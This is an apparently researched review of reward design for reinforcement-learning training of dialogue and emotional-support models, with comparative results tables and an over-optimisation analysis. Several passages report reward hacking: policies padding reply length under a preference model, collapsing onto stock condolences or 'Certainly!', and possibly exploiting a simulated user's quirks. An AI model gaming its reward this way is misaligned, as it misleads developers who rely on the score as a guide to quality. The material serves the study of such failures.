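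### Training on the cosine

Pappone and colleagues compared cosine similarity with several alternative rewards on explanations of Italian medical-school exam questions, a teaching task rather than dialogue. Tutors wrote the reference explanations. Each reinforcement-learning run sampled six outputs per question for 1,000 steps and also rewarded the correct answer, the required format and the presence of written reasoning. Only the reward for the explanation varied between runs. Three language models then compared the outputs in pairs, and the team converted the results to Elo ratings, the rating system used in chess.

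The cosine reward had the highest rating, at 1554.4. ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, reached 1507.1 and the baseline model 1466.8. On the usual Elo scale, these gaps mean that the cosine-trained model would win about 57% of comparisons with the ROUGE model and 62% with the baseline. Adding ROUGE to the cosine reward lowered the rating slightly, to 1542.3. Using an LLM judge as the reward gave a rating of only 1480.6 and more variation between runs. This is the most surprising result, since the judge costs far more to run.

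The cosine seems to have improved the explanations but not the answers, because accuracy was 0.58 with all three rewards, up from 0.465 for the baseline. However, no person rated the explanations, and Pappone and colleagues did not test a preference reward model. The test questions covered logic, mathematics and physics, where an explanation that differs greatly from the tutor's is fairly likely to be wrong, whereas a reply to a grieving person can differ greatly from the reference and still be good.

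Plashchinsky used much simpler tasks: mixing colours, finding antonyms, naming categories, copying sentences and rewriting happy sentences as sad ones. The policies were versions of GPT-2 with 124 million or 774 million parameters, and GPT-4o mini supplied the references. The alternative reward was 1 for a correct output, which in most tasks meant an exact match, and 0 otherwise. This reward stayed near zero on all five tasks, while the cosine reward rose on each, reaching about 0.7 to 0.8 for antonyms.

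A policy that almost never produces an exact match almost never gets a reward under exact matching, whereas cosine similarity gives partial credit to near misses. This is an advantage, but exact matching is a weak baseline because few people would propose it as a reward for dialogue. Each training curve also plots the reward used in that run, so the curves don't show how many outputs were right.

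The sad-sentence task is the closest to emotional conversation, and its result is less encouraging. The reward jumped to about 0.4, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and stopped there, while the policy's choice of words became almost deterministic. Plashchinsky concludes that the policy had found a family of negative rewrites that scored well and kept using them. The equivalent in a supportive dialogue model would be repeated use of a stock condolence.

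Zhang and colleagues provide the most useful comparison with fine-tuning, again outside dialogue. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to translate between Tibetan and Chinese and to write Tibetan headlines. One version was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples and trained on the rest using GRPO with the similarity reward. The other was fine-tuned on all the examples. GPT-5.2 compared the outputs, which were not labelled by model.

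| Measure | Translation: fine-tuning | Translation: similarity reward | Headlines: fine-tuning | Headlines: similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine to the references | 0.828 | 0.716 | 0.650 | 0.640 |
| Comparisons won | 59.2% | 33.5% | 35.1% | 51.2% |
| Chinese reading test | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

Fine-tuning did better on translation, where its outputs even had a higher cosine similarity to the references than those of the model trained with that similarity as its reward. The similarity reward did better on headlines. A translation has to convey what the original says, but an article can have many good headlines, so the results suggest that the similarity reward improves relative to fine-tuning as a task becomes more open-ended. This is the most encouraging result for dialogue, because conversation is even more open-ended, but it rests on only two tasks and one LLM judge.

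The reading test measures how much general Chinese ability each model kept after translation training, and the model trained with the similarity reward did better on it than the fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to scoring meaning instead of exact words. But the fine-tuned model went through the data three times at a learning rate 40 times as high, so gentler training might explain much of the difference. They also compared two rewards, each combined with the language rule, and the cosine reward led to an average similarity of 0.72 and BLEU to 0.64. This result is less informative than it looks, because a model trained to increase cosine similarity should do better when tested on it.

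### Word overlap as a reward

If closeness to a reference is a good basis for a reward, even a crude measure of closeness, such as BLEU, might work. BLEU takes the proportions of the reply's one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and multiplies their geometric mean by a brevity penalty. With several references, a sequence can match any of them. The penalty is 1 if the reply is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where c is the reply's length and r the reference's, so a reply half as long as its reference keeps 37% of its score.

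Chang and colleagues tested whether BLEU picks the replies that people prefer. They used about 900 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own question, and left out ties. With five references written by language models, BLEU's choice matched the user's 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model. For a 27-billion-parameter reward model, the figure is 75.6% in the paper's introduction and 77.6% in its detailed results. BERTScore and ROUGE-L performed about as well as BLEU when all three used a single reference from Claude.

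These figures are striking for a measure that only counts matching words, but always choosing the longer answer agreed with users 65.1% of the time, so BLEU improved on that rule by about nine points. The two reward models also belong to the older Skywork generation, and their successors score well above them on reward benchmarks. Agreement also depends heavily on the reference. It fell to 60.9%, below the rate for choosing the longer answer, when BLEU used one reference from a model with half a billion parameters.

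These were real exchanges between people and chatbots, so they are closer to dialogue than translation is. But in a larger sample of 18,219 from the same source, about 36% were information seeking, 6% role play and 4.5% advice, and emotional support had no category of its own.

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the GRPO reward for instruction following. They chose the 5,000 prompts on which the starting model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. People wrote just under half of the references in the pool, and language models wrote the rest. The table gives averages over four benchmarks, all scored by an LLM judge.

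| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (a brief SFT for Llama) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, as many steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO with random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO with preference reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |

BLEU came close to the preference reward model on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, trailed it on the smaller Qwen model and slightly beat it on Llama. Random rewards had little effect or made results worse, so the gains came from the references. But fine-tuning for the same number of steps beat BLEU on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. These results support using references in place of preference labels, but they don't show that a developer with references needs reinforcement learning.

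Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers from the larger Qwen model without knowing which reward had produced which answer. One judged the BLEU-trained model at least as good in 67.5% of cases and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so the second annotator may have preferred the model trained with the preference reward somewhat more often. On the creative tasks in one benchmark, where one would expect a single reference to do the most harm, the BLEU-trained model scored 66.7 and the preference-trained model 67.2.

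A policy can evidently move closer to its references overall while picking up a mannerism that is rare in them, which weakens the idea that references tie a policy to their writers' style. After training on BLEU, 27% of the larger Qwen model's answers and 52% of the smaller one's began with "Certainly!", a word that appears in fewer than 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency left over from pretraining.

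In smaller runs on 1,000 prompts, BERTScore with five references averaged 44.2, about the same as the preference reward model at 44.1. This is evidence that an embedding-based reward can match a preference model, although BERTScore compares individual tokens rather than taking the plain cosine of two texts. But a good reference has to be one the policy can approach. With references from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a clearly stronger model than the policy, the average was 34.6, hardly better than no training. The brevity penalty may be part of the explanation, since Gemini's replies averaged 670 tokens and the policy could write at most 512.

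### Adding human ratings to the comparison

PrefBERT, the scorer that Li and colleagues built, adds information about which departures from the reference people mind, which BLEU and cosine similarity lack. It is a 150-million-parameter network that outputs a number between 0 and 1. The team trained it on 19,000 rated examples, rescaling the five-point ratings so that a 4 becomes 0.75 and minimising the squared error. Where a cosine compares two vectors that the encoder computed separately, PrefBERT processes the reply and the reference together, so it can learn that one missing sentence matters and another doesn't. Like the cosine, it doesn't take the user's message as input.

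Li and colleagues used PrefBERT and three other rewards to train small Qwen models to write long answers to questions and instructions. This task was not dialogue either, although one source of PrefBERT's ratings includes emotional intelligence as a category. The results below are for the 3-billion-parameter model, and ratings are out of 5.

| Training | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Words per answer |
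|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| SFT | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| GRPO with ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| GRPO with BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| GRPO with preference reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| GRPO with PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |

GPT-4 gave about equal ratings to the models trained with PrefBERT and with the preference reward model. Four of the authors also rated answers to 150 prompts without seeing the models' names. They ranked the PrefBERT model first among the trained models and the preference-reward model well below the untrained one, and they found the preference-reward model's answers far too long. This supports the claim that training with a reference keeps a policy's answers to a sensible length, but the claim doesn't always hold. In Chang and colleagues' experiment with the larger Qwen model, the preference reward model led to shorter answers than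 BLEU did.

PrefBERT's average human rating is only 0.05 points higher than ROUGE-L's, and even that lead is doubtful, because the paper reports an overall average of 3.36 for PrefBERT but scores of 3.55, 3.6 and 3.5 on the three datasets. PrefBERT's lead is clearer in the share of answers rated 4 or higher, at 51% against about 42% for both ROUGE-L and BERTScore, but these overall figures come from the same table and may also be wrong.

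Li and colleagues' results for BERTScore weaken the case for plain similarity rewards. Using it as the reward left the human rating of the 3-billion-parameter model almost unchanged and lowered GPT-4's rating. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GPT-4's rating fell from 3.21 to 2.47. Chang and colleagues found the same measure competitive with a preference reward model, and the most likely reason for the difference is the references. They started mostly from models without instruction training and used references from strong language models, whereas Li and colleagues started from instruction-trained models and took many references from Reddit, where answers can be casual or wrong. Fine-tuning on those references harmed the 3-billion-parameter model even more than the BERTScore reward did, and harmed the smaller model about as much. Similarity to a reference can only help if the reference is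 better than what the policy already writes, and many human replies in existing datasets may not be better than what current dialogue models write.

### How far the results carry to conversation

The experiments so far cover explanation, translation, headlines and instructions. In most of these tasks, the reference determines much of what a good output must contain, so an output with a different meaning is usually worse. In conversation, a reply that differs completely from the reference may be just as good. The technical lessons should still apply to conversation: partial credit gives the policy more to learn from than exact matching, shaping changes which replies training reinforces, and weak references do harm. It is much less certain that the rewards would rank in the same order.

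Some dialogue projects use similarity rewards as one part of a larger design. *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing* (2026) includes BERTScore among its rewards for playing a character. BERTScore matches each token in the reply to the most similar token in the reference and averages these similarities to get the precision. It then matches each reference token to the reply in the same way to get the recall. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, clipped to a fixed range. One attraction for supportive dialogue is that adding ten tips to a good condolence should lower the precision, because the tips would match little in a short reference.

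Two projects in mental-health support keep the cosine but change what it compares. *Context-Emotion Aware Therapeutic Dialogue Generation* (2025) measures the similarity between the reply and the user's own message, alongside separate rewards for empathy, emotion and other qualities. This needs no reference and should discourage off-topic replies, but a reply that repeated the user's message verbatim would get the maximum score on that component. *Empathy-R1* (2025) first trains an encoder to place a question close to a professional counsellor's answer and far from less empathetic answers, then rewards the cosine between the question and the policy's answer. No single counsellor's answer is the target, so the reward works more like a learned judgement of which answers suit which questions.

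A developer could also keep the references and use more of them. Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, do this for social media posts. Their reward compares a new post with every past post in a collection, multiplies each cosine by a weight for how much engagement the past post received, and keeps the highest product. If a new post had a cosine of 0.9 to an unpopular post of weight 0.3 and 0.6 to a popular post of weight 0.8, it would score 0.48, because the products are 0.27 and 0.48. In dialogue, the same formula could use both a short condolence and a gentle question as references, so that neither kind of reply would lose points for differing from the other. Krishnan and Evans built only a prototype and left a full evaluation to future work.

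## The case for combining the two or scoring the user's reaction instead

Extra references give the policy more replies to match, but it is still rewarded for resembling one. A preference reward model has a different weakness in conversation, because it must grade each reply with nothing to compare it with. Some developers therefore combine the two approaches, so that a learned judge compares the policy's reply with a reference, or with the policy's other attempts, and picks the better one. Others score the reply's effect on the user instead of its text. A language model plays the user, and the policy earns a reward if this simulated user feels better by the end of the conversation.

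### A reference to beat

The policy can be rewarded when a judge prefers its reply to the reference, even if the two have nothing in common. This removes the ceiling imposed by cosine similarity, which penalizes a reply for differing from the reference even when the reply is better.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, trained a 32-billion-parameter companion model this way. Their judge is a generative reward model, so it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It reads the conversation, infers what this user is like and what they need at the moment, and decides whether the policy's reply or the reference suits them better:

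R = 1 if the judge prefers the policy's reply to the reference

R = 0 otherwise

Suppose the judge finds that replies B and C to the bereaved dog owner beat the reference but A and D do not. GRPO would give B and C an advantage of +1 and A and D an advantage of −1. If all four replies beat the reference, or none does, the prompt provides no training signal. The reference should therefore be about as good as what the policy already writes. The team used references that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written and graded 3 out of 5, and dropped prompts on which the policy already beat the reference reliably.

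Gemini also produced most of the judge's training data. The team used a language model to pick out human-annotated conversations that called for empathy. For each one, Gemini described the user's personality, preferences and sensitivities, wrote five replies and graded them from 1 to 5. The conversation's original annotator checked the results. Gemini then rewrote the weaker replies into a single best version, and each training pair consisted of this "golden" reply and a lower-graded one. The team did not rewrite replies graded 4 or 5 because doing so sometimes made them worse.

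Zhang and colleagues did not simply ask people to choose, because they expected annotators to pick what they themselves would like to hear. A warm reply that pleases an expressive person may feel intrusive to a guarded one. This is a fair criticism of onlookers' ratings, but the method replaces the onlooker's taste with Gemini's guess about the user's, and the human check can catch only some of the wrong guesses.

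The team trained the judge in two stages. An 8-billion-parameter version learned from the pairs and then generated many written judgements. The team kept those with sound reasoning and a correct verdict, corrected some by hand, and used them to train a 32-billion-parameter version. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward equal to a score between 0 and 1 for the reasoning if the verdict was correct, and 0 if it was wrong. When the team rewarded the verdict alone, the judge's reward quickly levelled off and its accuracy on held-out pairs later fell.

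For comparison, the team fine-tuned WorldPM-72B, a preference reward model that outputs a single score, on the same pairs. The table gives each judge's accuracy on two test sets. In one, the conversations and labels came from the same annotators as the training data. In the other, a different language model, Kimi K2, wrote the replies.

| Judge | Same annotators | Replies by Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
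| WorldPM-72B, fine-tuned | 98.00% | 78.29% |
| Echo-N1 judge, 32B | 93.30% | 69.00% |
| Echo-N1 judge, 8B | 83.15% | 53.50% |
| Qwen3-32B, without this training | 77.65% | 56.57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.83% | 91.97% |

The 32-billion-parameter judge's accuracy falls 24 points, to 69%, on unfamiliar replies. During reinforcement learning it judges replies from the policy, not from Gemini, so 69% may be the better guide to its accuracy there. WorldPM's lead comes partly from the scoring method. The generative judges had to pick the right reply in both presentation orders, so random guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% for WorldPM.

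Gemini's 91.97% fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that general-purpose models are unreliable judges of empathy. A more convincing objection is that Gemini needed a prompt of thousands of tokens for every judgement, and its performance collapsed when the team shortened it.

### Why the more accurate judge failed

WorldPM failed almost at once as a reward, although a developer going by the table would choose it over the team's own generative judge. Under both GRPO and a variant called DAPO, the policy's replies grew within a few steps until they hit the length limit. The golden replies had usually been longer than the rejected ones, and WorldPM had apparently learned to treat length as quality. With the generative judge, the reward rose steadily without the replies becoming much longer.

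This comparison changed several things at once. The generative judge was given a reference, could award only 0 or 1, and was paired with a second judge that rewarded human-sounding text and may itself have discouraged very long replies. To separate some of these factors, Zhang and colleagues varied how they used WorldPM. The hacking began after about 3,000 training samples when the reward was WorldPM's raw score, and after about 4,000 when it was WorldPM's estimate of the probability that the reply beats a reference. Rounding that probability to 0 or 1 delayed the hacking further.

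If WorldPM computes this probability in the Bradley-Terry way, as the sigmoid of the difference between two scores, the sigmoid would explain the delay. Subtracting the reference's score from every reply's score makes no difference to GRPO, but the sigmoid flattens large differences. Suppose, with invented numbers, that four increasingly long replies score 4, 5, 6 and 7 points above the reference. The raw scores give the longest reply an advantage of 1.34, while the probabilities (0.982, 0.993, 0.998 and 0.999) give it 0.91. Under a 0-or-1 reward, all four replies get 1, so every advantage is zero and the policy gains nothing by writing more. For a model like WorldPM, the reference may therefore help mainly by setting a level above which extra score brings little or no benefit. A policy can still use length to reach that level, so the reference would probably delay the problem rather than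 prevent it.

Held-out accuracy was also a poor guide for choosing the judge of human-sounding text. The team trained one version that took only the reply as input and another that took the whole conversation. The reply-only judge was right on 90.8% of ordinary test examples and on 90.6% of a difficult set, which the team built from machine-written outputs that an earlier judge had misclassified. The whole-conversation judge scored 89.5% and 31.3%. But training on the reply-only judge produced a policy that sounded natural and ignored the logic of the conversation, so the team had to use the whole-conversation judge.

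Echo-N1 did much better than its starting model in tests scored by language models. In 30 simulated conversations with users in difficulty, the starting model never met the criteria for success, while Echo-N1 met them in 14. Doubao 1.5 Character, a much larger commercial companion model, met them in 4, and the strongest general models did better than Echo-N1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored these conversations and had also supplied the reward's examples of good empathy, so the test may favour the same style of empathy as the reward. Training also lowered the model's score on the team's private test of memory, consistency and common sense in conversation. The score fell from 45.5 to 29.1 after supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 34.6.

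### Credit for a draw

Echo-N1's policy had to beat its reference. *PEER* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a less strict rule for emotional support and rewards any reply at least as good as the reference. A copy of a good reference still gets the full reward, as it would under a cosine reward, but so does a completely different reply of equal quality.

However, the reply makes up a small part of the total reward. Before replying, the policy writes an analysis of the conversation, an assessment of the user's emotions (using a photograph of their face if there is one) and a choice of strategy. The reward model gives 0.5 points for each sound step and 0.5 for the reply, and a complete output earns 1 more point. A policy could therefore earn 2.5 of the 3 points while always writing worse replies than the reference.

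The reward model is also better at checking the steps than at comparing replies. For each pair of replies, it judges whether the first is better, the second is better, they are about equal, or neither is acceptable. It matched the human label 62.15% of the time, compared with 51.92% for GPT-4o, so the training helped. Some of the remaining errors probably reflect real disagreement, since agreement between annotators on replies was moderate, with a kappa of 0.56.

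*PEER* also uses cosine similarity, but to make replies less alike. Training made the policy repetitive, so the team divided each reward by a penalty:

adjusted reward = reward / ((1 + τh) × (1 + τg))

Here h is the average cosine between the output and the earlier messages in the conversation, and g is the average cosine between the output and the other outputs in its group. The factor τ is close to 1 except when the outputs are only a few words long, so that a "hello" is not penalized. With τ at 1 and h at 0.5, a score of 3 points falls to 1.43 if g is 0.4 and to 1.11 if g is 0.8.

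The next table shows what each stage of training contributed. The emotion score comes from SAGE, a test in which a language model plays a person seeking support and updates a score for that person's feelings after every reply. The BERTScore column gives similarity to human replies in a separate single-turn test.

| 8-billion-parameter model | Final emotion score | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 72.5 | 84.4 |
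| After SFT | 26.0 | 88.7 |
| With the reward model added | 73.5 | 88.7 |
| With the repetition penalty added | 85.1 | 88.7 |

Fine-tuning on the references made the replies more like human ones but left the simulated users far less happy. Reinforcement learning then reversed that drop without making the replies any less similar to the human ones. However, the reward model alone brought the policy only about a point above where it had started, and nearly all of the net gain came from the repetition penalty. This is good evidence for penalising repetition but weaker evidence for comparing replies with a reference, because the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that comparison from the effect of the rewards for reasoning.

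Wang and colleagues also had three human annotators compare the model's replies in 200 cases with those of GPT-4o and two open models, and they describe its performance as competitive. They gave all the models the same three-step prompt because the general models' usual replies were too easy to recognise.

### Comparing replies with their rivals

A developer without references can compare the policy's replies with one another. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CPO*, do this for role-play, where the policy speaks as a given character. They argue that an LLM judge is unstable when it scores one reply at a time, so the same reply might get 0.8 once and 0.7 or 0.9 another time. GRPO then magnifies this noise if the replies are all about equally good. CPO instead has the judge score the whole group of 16 replies together in one prompt. It otherwise uses GRPO with a penalty for excessive length.

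Ye and colleagues tested joint scoring on 50 conversations with five candidate replies each. It raised the correlation with human ratings by 25% for DeepSeek-R1, 21% for GPT-4o and 15% for Qwen2.5-72B. They used the Qwen model, which improved least, as the judge in training. There it had to compare 16 replies, which may be harder than comparing five.

The policies improved much less than the judges. These are average scores on CharacterEval, a role-play benchmark:

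| Starting model | SFT | GRPO, one reply at a time | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.38 | 3.37 | 3.38 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.20 | 3.16 | 3.20 |

CPO beats ordinary GRPO on all three models, but on two of them it only matches the model before reinforcement learning. On the benchmark's empathy measure, the smaller Qwen model rose from 3.12 to 3.23 and the larger one fell from 3.24 to 3.20. Gains over SFT were somewhat more consistent on a second benchmark, ranging from 0.02 to 0.16 points.

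Three graduate students then compared policies based on the smaller Qwen model across 50 scenarios of 15 turns each. They preferred CPO to both alternatives, though by a smaller margin than an LLM judge did. Their agreement was moderate (kappa = 0.473). The human evaluation therefore supports joint scoring but does not suggest a dramatic improvement.

A judge that scores many replies in one prompt may favour whichever comes first. To guard against this, Cao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation*, present a method called PPR-GDE that splits each group into random pairs and shows the judge every pair twice, in opposite orders. If the two verdicts disagree, the pair counts as a tie and neither reply affects training. Otherwise, the loser gets a fixed negative reward and the winner gets a positive reward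 that shrinks with its length, so a winner ten times as long as the shortest one gets a tenth as much.

Random pairing makes a reply's reward depend on which opponent it draws, a problem that a fixed reference avoids. Suppose the draw pairs the two condolences to the dog owner, B and C, and pairs the advice list A with the off-topic reply D. C beats B, and A beats D. If A is ten times as long as C, the advantages are 0.39 for A, −0.92 for B, 1.46 for C and −0.92 for D. B, the condolence with tips, is discouraged as much as the off-topic reply because it drew the strongest opponent. The effect of the draw should average out over many training steps, but it adds noise in the meantime.

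A second reward in PPR-GDE encourages variety. The reply whose embedding lies furthest from its subgroup's average gets the largest bonus. If the replies are all very close together, no reply gets a bonus, which avoids magnifying trivial differences.

On a 3-billion-parameter model, PPR-GDE scored 4.99 for consistency with the role, compared with 4.88 for GRPO. Its replies to a single prompt formed an average of 2.27 clusters of meaning, compared with 1.98 for GRPO and 3.28 for the untrained model. When Cao and colleagues replaced the pairwise comparison with a single score per reply but kept the bonus for variety, consistency fell to 4.22 and the average number of clusters rose to 7.67. They take this as proof that pairwise comparison is critical, but its main contribution may be to keep the bonus from outweighing consistency. Without the bonus, pairwise comparison scored 4.97, only slightly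 above GRPO's 4.88.

The variety came with a drop in basic answer quality in role, from 3.11 before training to 2.60, though GRPO did slightly worse at 2.51. Language models judged the answers, and Cao and colleagues leave human evaluation to future work.

### Scoring the user's reaction

The methods described so far reward a single reply to an existing conversation. They cannot measure whether a question about the dog would have led the owner to open up, because the owner never answers. *Echo-N1* acknowledges this limit and proposes training with simulated users as a next step.

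Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had already built such a system in *RLVER*, using SAGE for both training and testing.

1. A language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, receives a persona, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention, and opens the conversation as that user.
2. The policy replies.
3. DeepSeek-V3 reasons about how this user would feel on reading the reply, updates an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the user's next message to fit the new mood.
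4. The exchange continues until the user reaches the goal, the score drops to zero, or ten turns have passed.
5. The final emotion score, divided by 100, becomes the reward for the entire conversation, and PPO or GRPO updates the policy.

The best argument for this design is that people want different things. One dog owner may want to talk about the dog, while another may want to know what to do with its bed. A preference reward model tends to favour whichever reply more annotators liked. In RLVER, each simulated user reacts according to an intention hidden from the policy, so the policy does better if it learns to find out what the user wants. A reply that only asks a question can also earn a high reward through the conversation it leads to.

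Wang and colleagues call the emotion scores verifiable because each change follows from written reasoning that anyone can inspect. That term is too strong, since nothing outside DeepSeek-V3 makes 65 the correct score for a condolence, whereas an exam answer can be checked against a fact outside the model.

The measured gains are nonetheless very large. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 500 scenarios, with and without an instruction to write out its thoughts before each reply. The table compares the results with two leading models of mid-2025. The Sentient Benchmark uses emotional support conversations, and the second test uses everyday chat, which the training did not include.

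| Model | Sentient Benchmark | Everyday chat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 37.8 |
| GRPO | 68.3 | 49.2 |
| GRPO with written thoughts | 72.0 | 53.0 |
| PPO | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| PPO with written thoughts | 79.2 | 62.1 |
| OpenAI o3 | 62.7 | 83.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 83.3 |

The best version's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2, and the share of conversations that ended with the user in a very low mood fell from 76% to 9%. Its scores for mathematics and instruction following dropped by less than two points. It beat o3 on emotional support but remained about 21 points behind it in everyday chat, so it had learned emotional support much more than general conversation.

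The team also labeled each reply with DeepSeek-V3 and found that praise and deeper forms of empathy became much more common, while advice stayed rare. Longer replies don't seem to explain the gains. But policies that didn't write out their thoughts tended to settle on safe phrases such as "I'm here for you". Rewarding the user's reaction evidently doesn't prevent stock condolences, at least if the simulated user accepts them.

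A single reward for a whole conversation also doesn't show which replies helped. If a user's emotion score goes from 50 to 65, then to 45, then to 80, the final reward of 0.80 reinforces all three replies, including the second, which made the user feel worse.

### How far to trust a simulated user

A simulated user is a proxy for a real one, just as a preference score is a proxy for quality. In RLVER, the same language model plays the user in training and in the main test, so any quirk it has will affect both. If that model, DeepSeek-V3, rates praise more highly than people do, training will teach the policy to praise, and the test will count the praise as empathy. The rise in praise is consistent with this, but also with the more favourable explanation that people in distress benefit from hearing what they have done well.

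Wang and colleagues built a more demanding version of the user that revealed less about its feelings and accepted 33.1% of the policy's attempts to help, compared with 52.4% for the original. They then trained policies with PPO on each version and tested each policy on both.

| Policy | Ordinary user in the test | Demanding user in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ordinary user, written thoughts | 79.2 | 59.6 |
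| Trained on demanding user, written thoughts | 66.4 | 44.7 |
| Trained on ordinary user, no written thoughts | 61.7 | 47.7 |
| Trained on demanding user, no written thoughts | 19.8 | 25.9 |

The best policy lost about 20 points with the demanding user, though that user is presumably harder for any policy to please. More surprisingly, training on the demanding user gave worse results even when the test used the same user. Wang and colleagues suggest that a reserved user gives a weak policy too little feedback to learn from. This is a practical problem for the approach because real people in distress are often reserved, so the simulated users most like them may be the worst to train on. The experiment also changed the user's character within a single simulation framework, so it is a limited test of whether the results depend on quirks of the simulator.

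SAGE's emotion scores have some external support, since they correlate strongly with scores on a standard psychological questionnaire about relationships and with ratings of empathy in individual replies. But a correlation measured across a range of models may weaken once a policy is trained to raise the score.

*PEER* ran SAGE with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each playing the user, and averaged the results. Its policy scored 85.1 without training on a simulated user's emotions. The models and conversation lengths differ from RLVER's, so comparing the two scores doesn't show which reward is better. But the scores do show that a judge of replies and a simulated user can favour some of the same behaviour. Luck or a policy exploiting quirks in its reward wouldn't easily explain this overlap.

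*Echo-N1* raises a different objection to SAGE, that the same model both writes the user's messages and scores how the user feels. In its own test, one language model plays the user without knowing the criteria, and another judges the conversation. This should make it harder for a friendly performance to inflate the score, although language models still do both jobs.

Even with a perfect simulation of the user, developers would still have to choose what to reward. RLVER rewards the user's mood at the end of a conversation of at most ten turns. Someone whose dog died that morning might feel sadder after a good conversation about the dog than after a few compliments, but be grateful for the conversation a week later.

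## When a rising reward stops meaning better dialogue

A simulated user's mood, a preference model's score and the cosine similarity between embeddings are all indirect measures of conversation quality. Early in training, the score and the quality of the conversation usually improve together. Later, the score may keep rising while the replies get worse, a problem called over-optimisation. Researchers often describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Preference models and similarity measures may not be equally prone to the problem. Most of the measurements concern rewards learned from preferences, and even for those, the fall in quality depends on what kind of mistakes the reward makes.

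### How a weak penalty favours a reward's mistakes

In symbols, the formula described earlier for the best policy under the older form of the KL penalty is:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the starting policy, β is the weight of the penalty, and ∝ means "is proportional to". *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same formula but defines β as the inverse of this weight, so β multiplies the reward.

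Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of the starting policy's replies to the bereaved dog owner are bland, 9.9% are good condolences and 0.1% are long and rambling. The reward model correctly gives the bland replies 0 and the good ones 1, but it mistakenly gives the rambling ones 1.5. The formula then produces these policies:

| Penalty weight | Bland | Good | Rambling | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
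| Starting policy | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 76.7% | 22.9% | 0.4% | 0.24 |
| β = 0.25 | 13.4% | 80.6% | 6.0% | 0.90 |
| β = 0.1 | under 0.1% | 40.0% | 60.0% | 1.30 |
| β = 0.04 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 1.50 |

Each cut in β raises the average reward, but the share of good replies peaks and then collapses. At first, weakening the penalty moves probability from bland replies to good ones. Eventually, it moves nearly all the probability to the highest-scoring replies, no matter how rare they were at the start.

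A real training run may take a while to reach that point, because with four replies per prompt, the starting policy would write a rambling reply only about once every 250 prompts.

### The measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) traced this rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they used 90,000 of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

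They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the policy itself doesn't change but writes n replies, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In both cases they measured how far the optimised policy had moved from the starting one as

d = √KL(optimised policy ‖ starting policy)

and found that two simple curves fitted the gold score:

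- best-of-n: gain in gold score = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: gain in gold score = d(α − β log d)

In these curves, α and β are constants fitted to the data. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the later losses build up. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight in the previous formula.

With α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, the gain on the best-of-n curve is 1.2 at d = 2 and peaks at 1.6 at d = 4. It falls back to zero at d = 8, where the chosen replies are no better than the starting policy's. But the KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 4, a KL divergence of 16, would take about 24 million replies per prompt. With 1,000 replies, d is about 2.4 and the gain is about 1.35 and still rising.

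Reinforcement learning doesn't have this practical limit, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β × d. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.3, the gain again peaks at about 1.6, but at d = 5.3, and it falls back to zero only at d = 14.4. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that reinforcement learning has to move the policy further to produce the same improvement or the same damage. Distance is therefore a poor way to compare optimisation methods.

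The best-of-n curve has better support than the reinforcement learning curve. The team chose the best-of-n curve from results for n up to 1,000, and it then held in a new experiment with n up to 60,000. They settled on the reinforcement learning curve after trying several alternatives, and it can't be right for very small d, where its slope is infinite.

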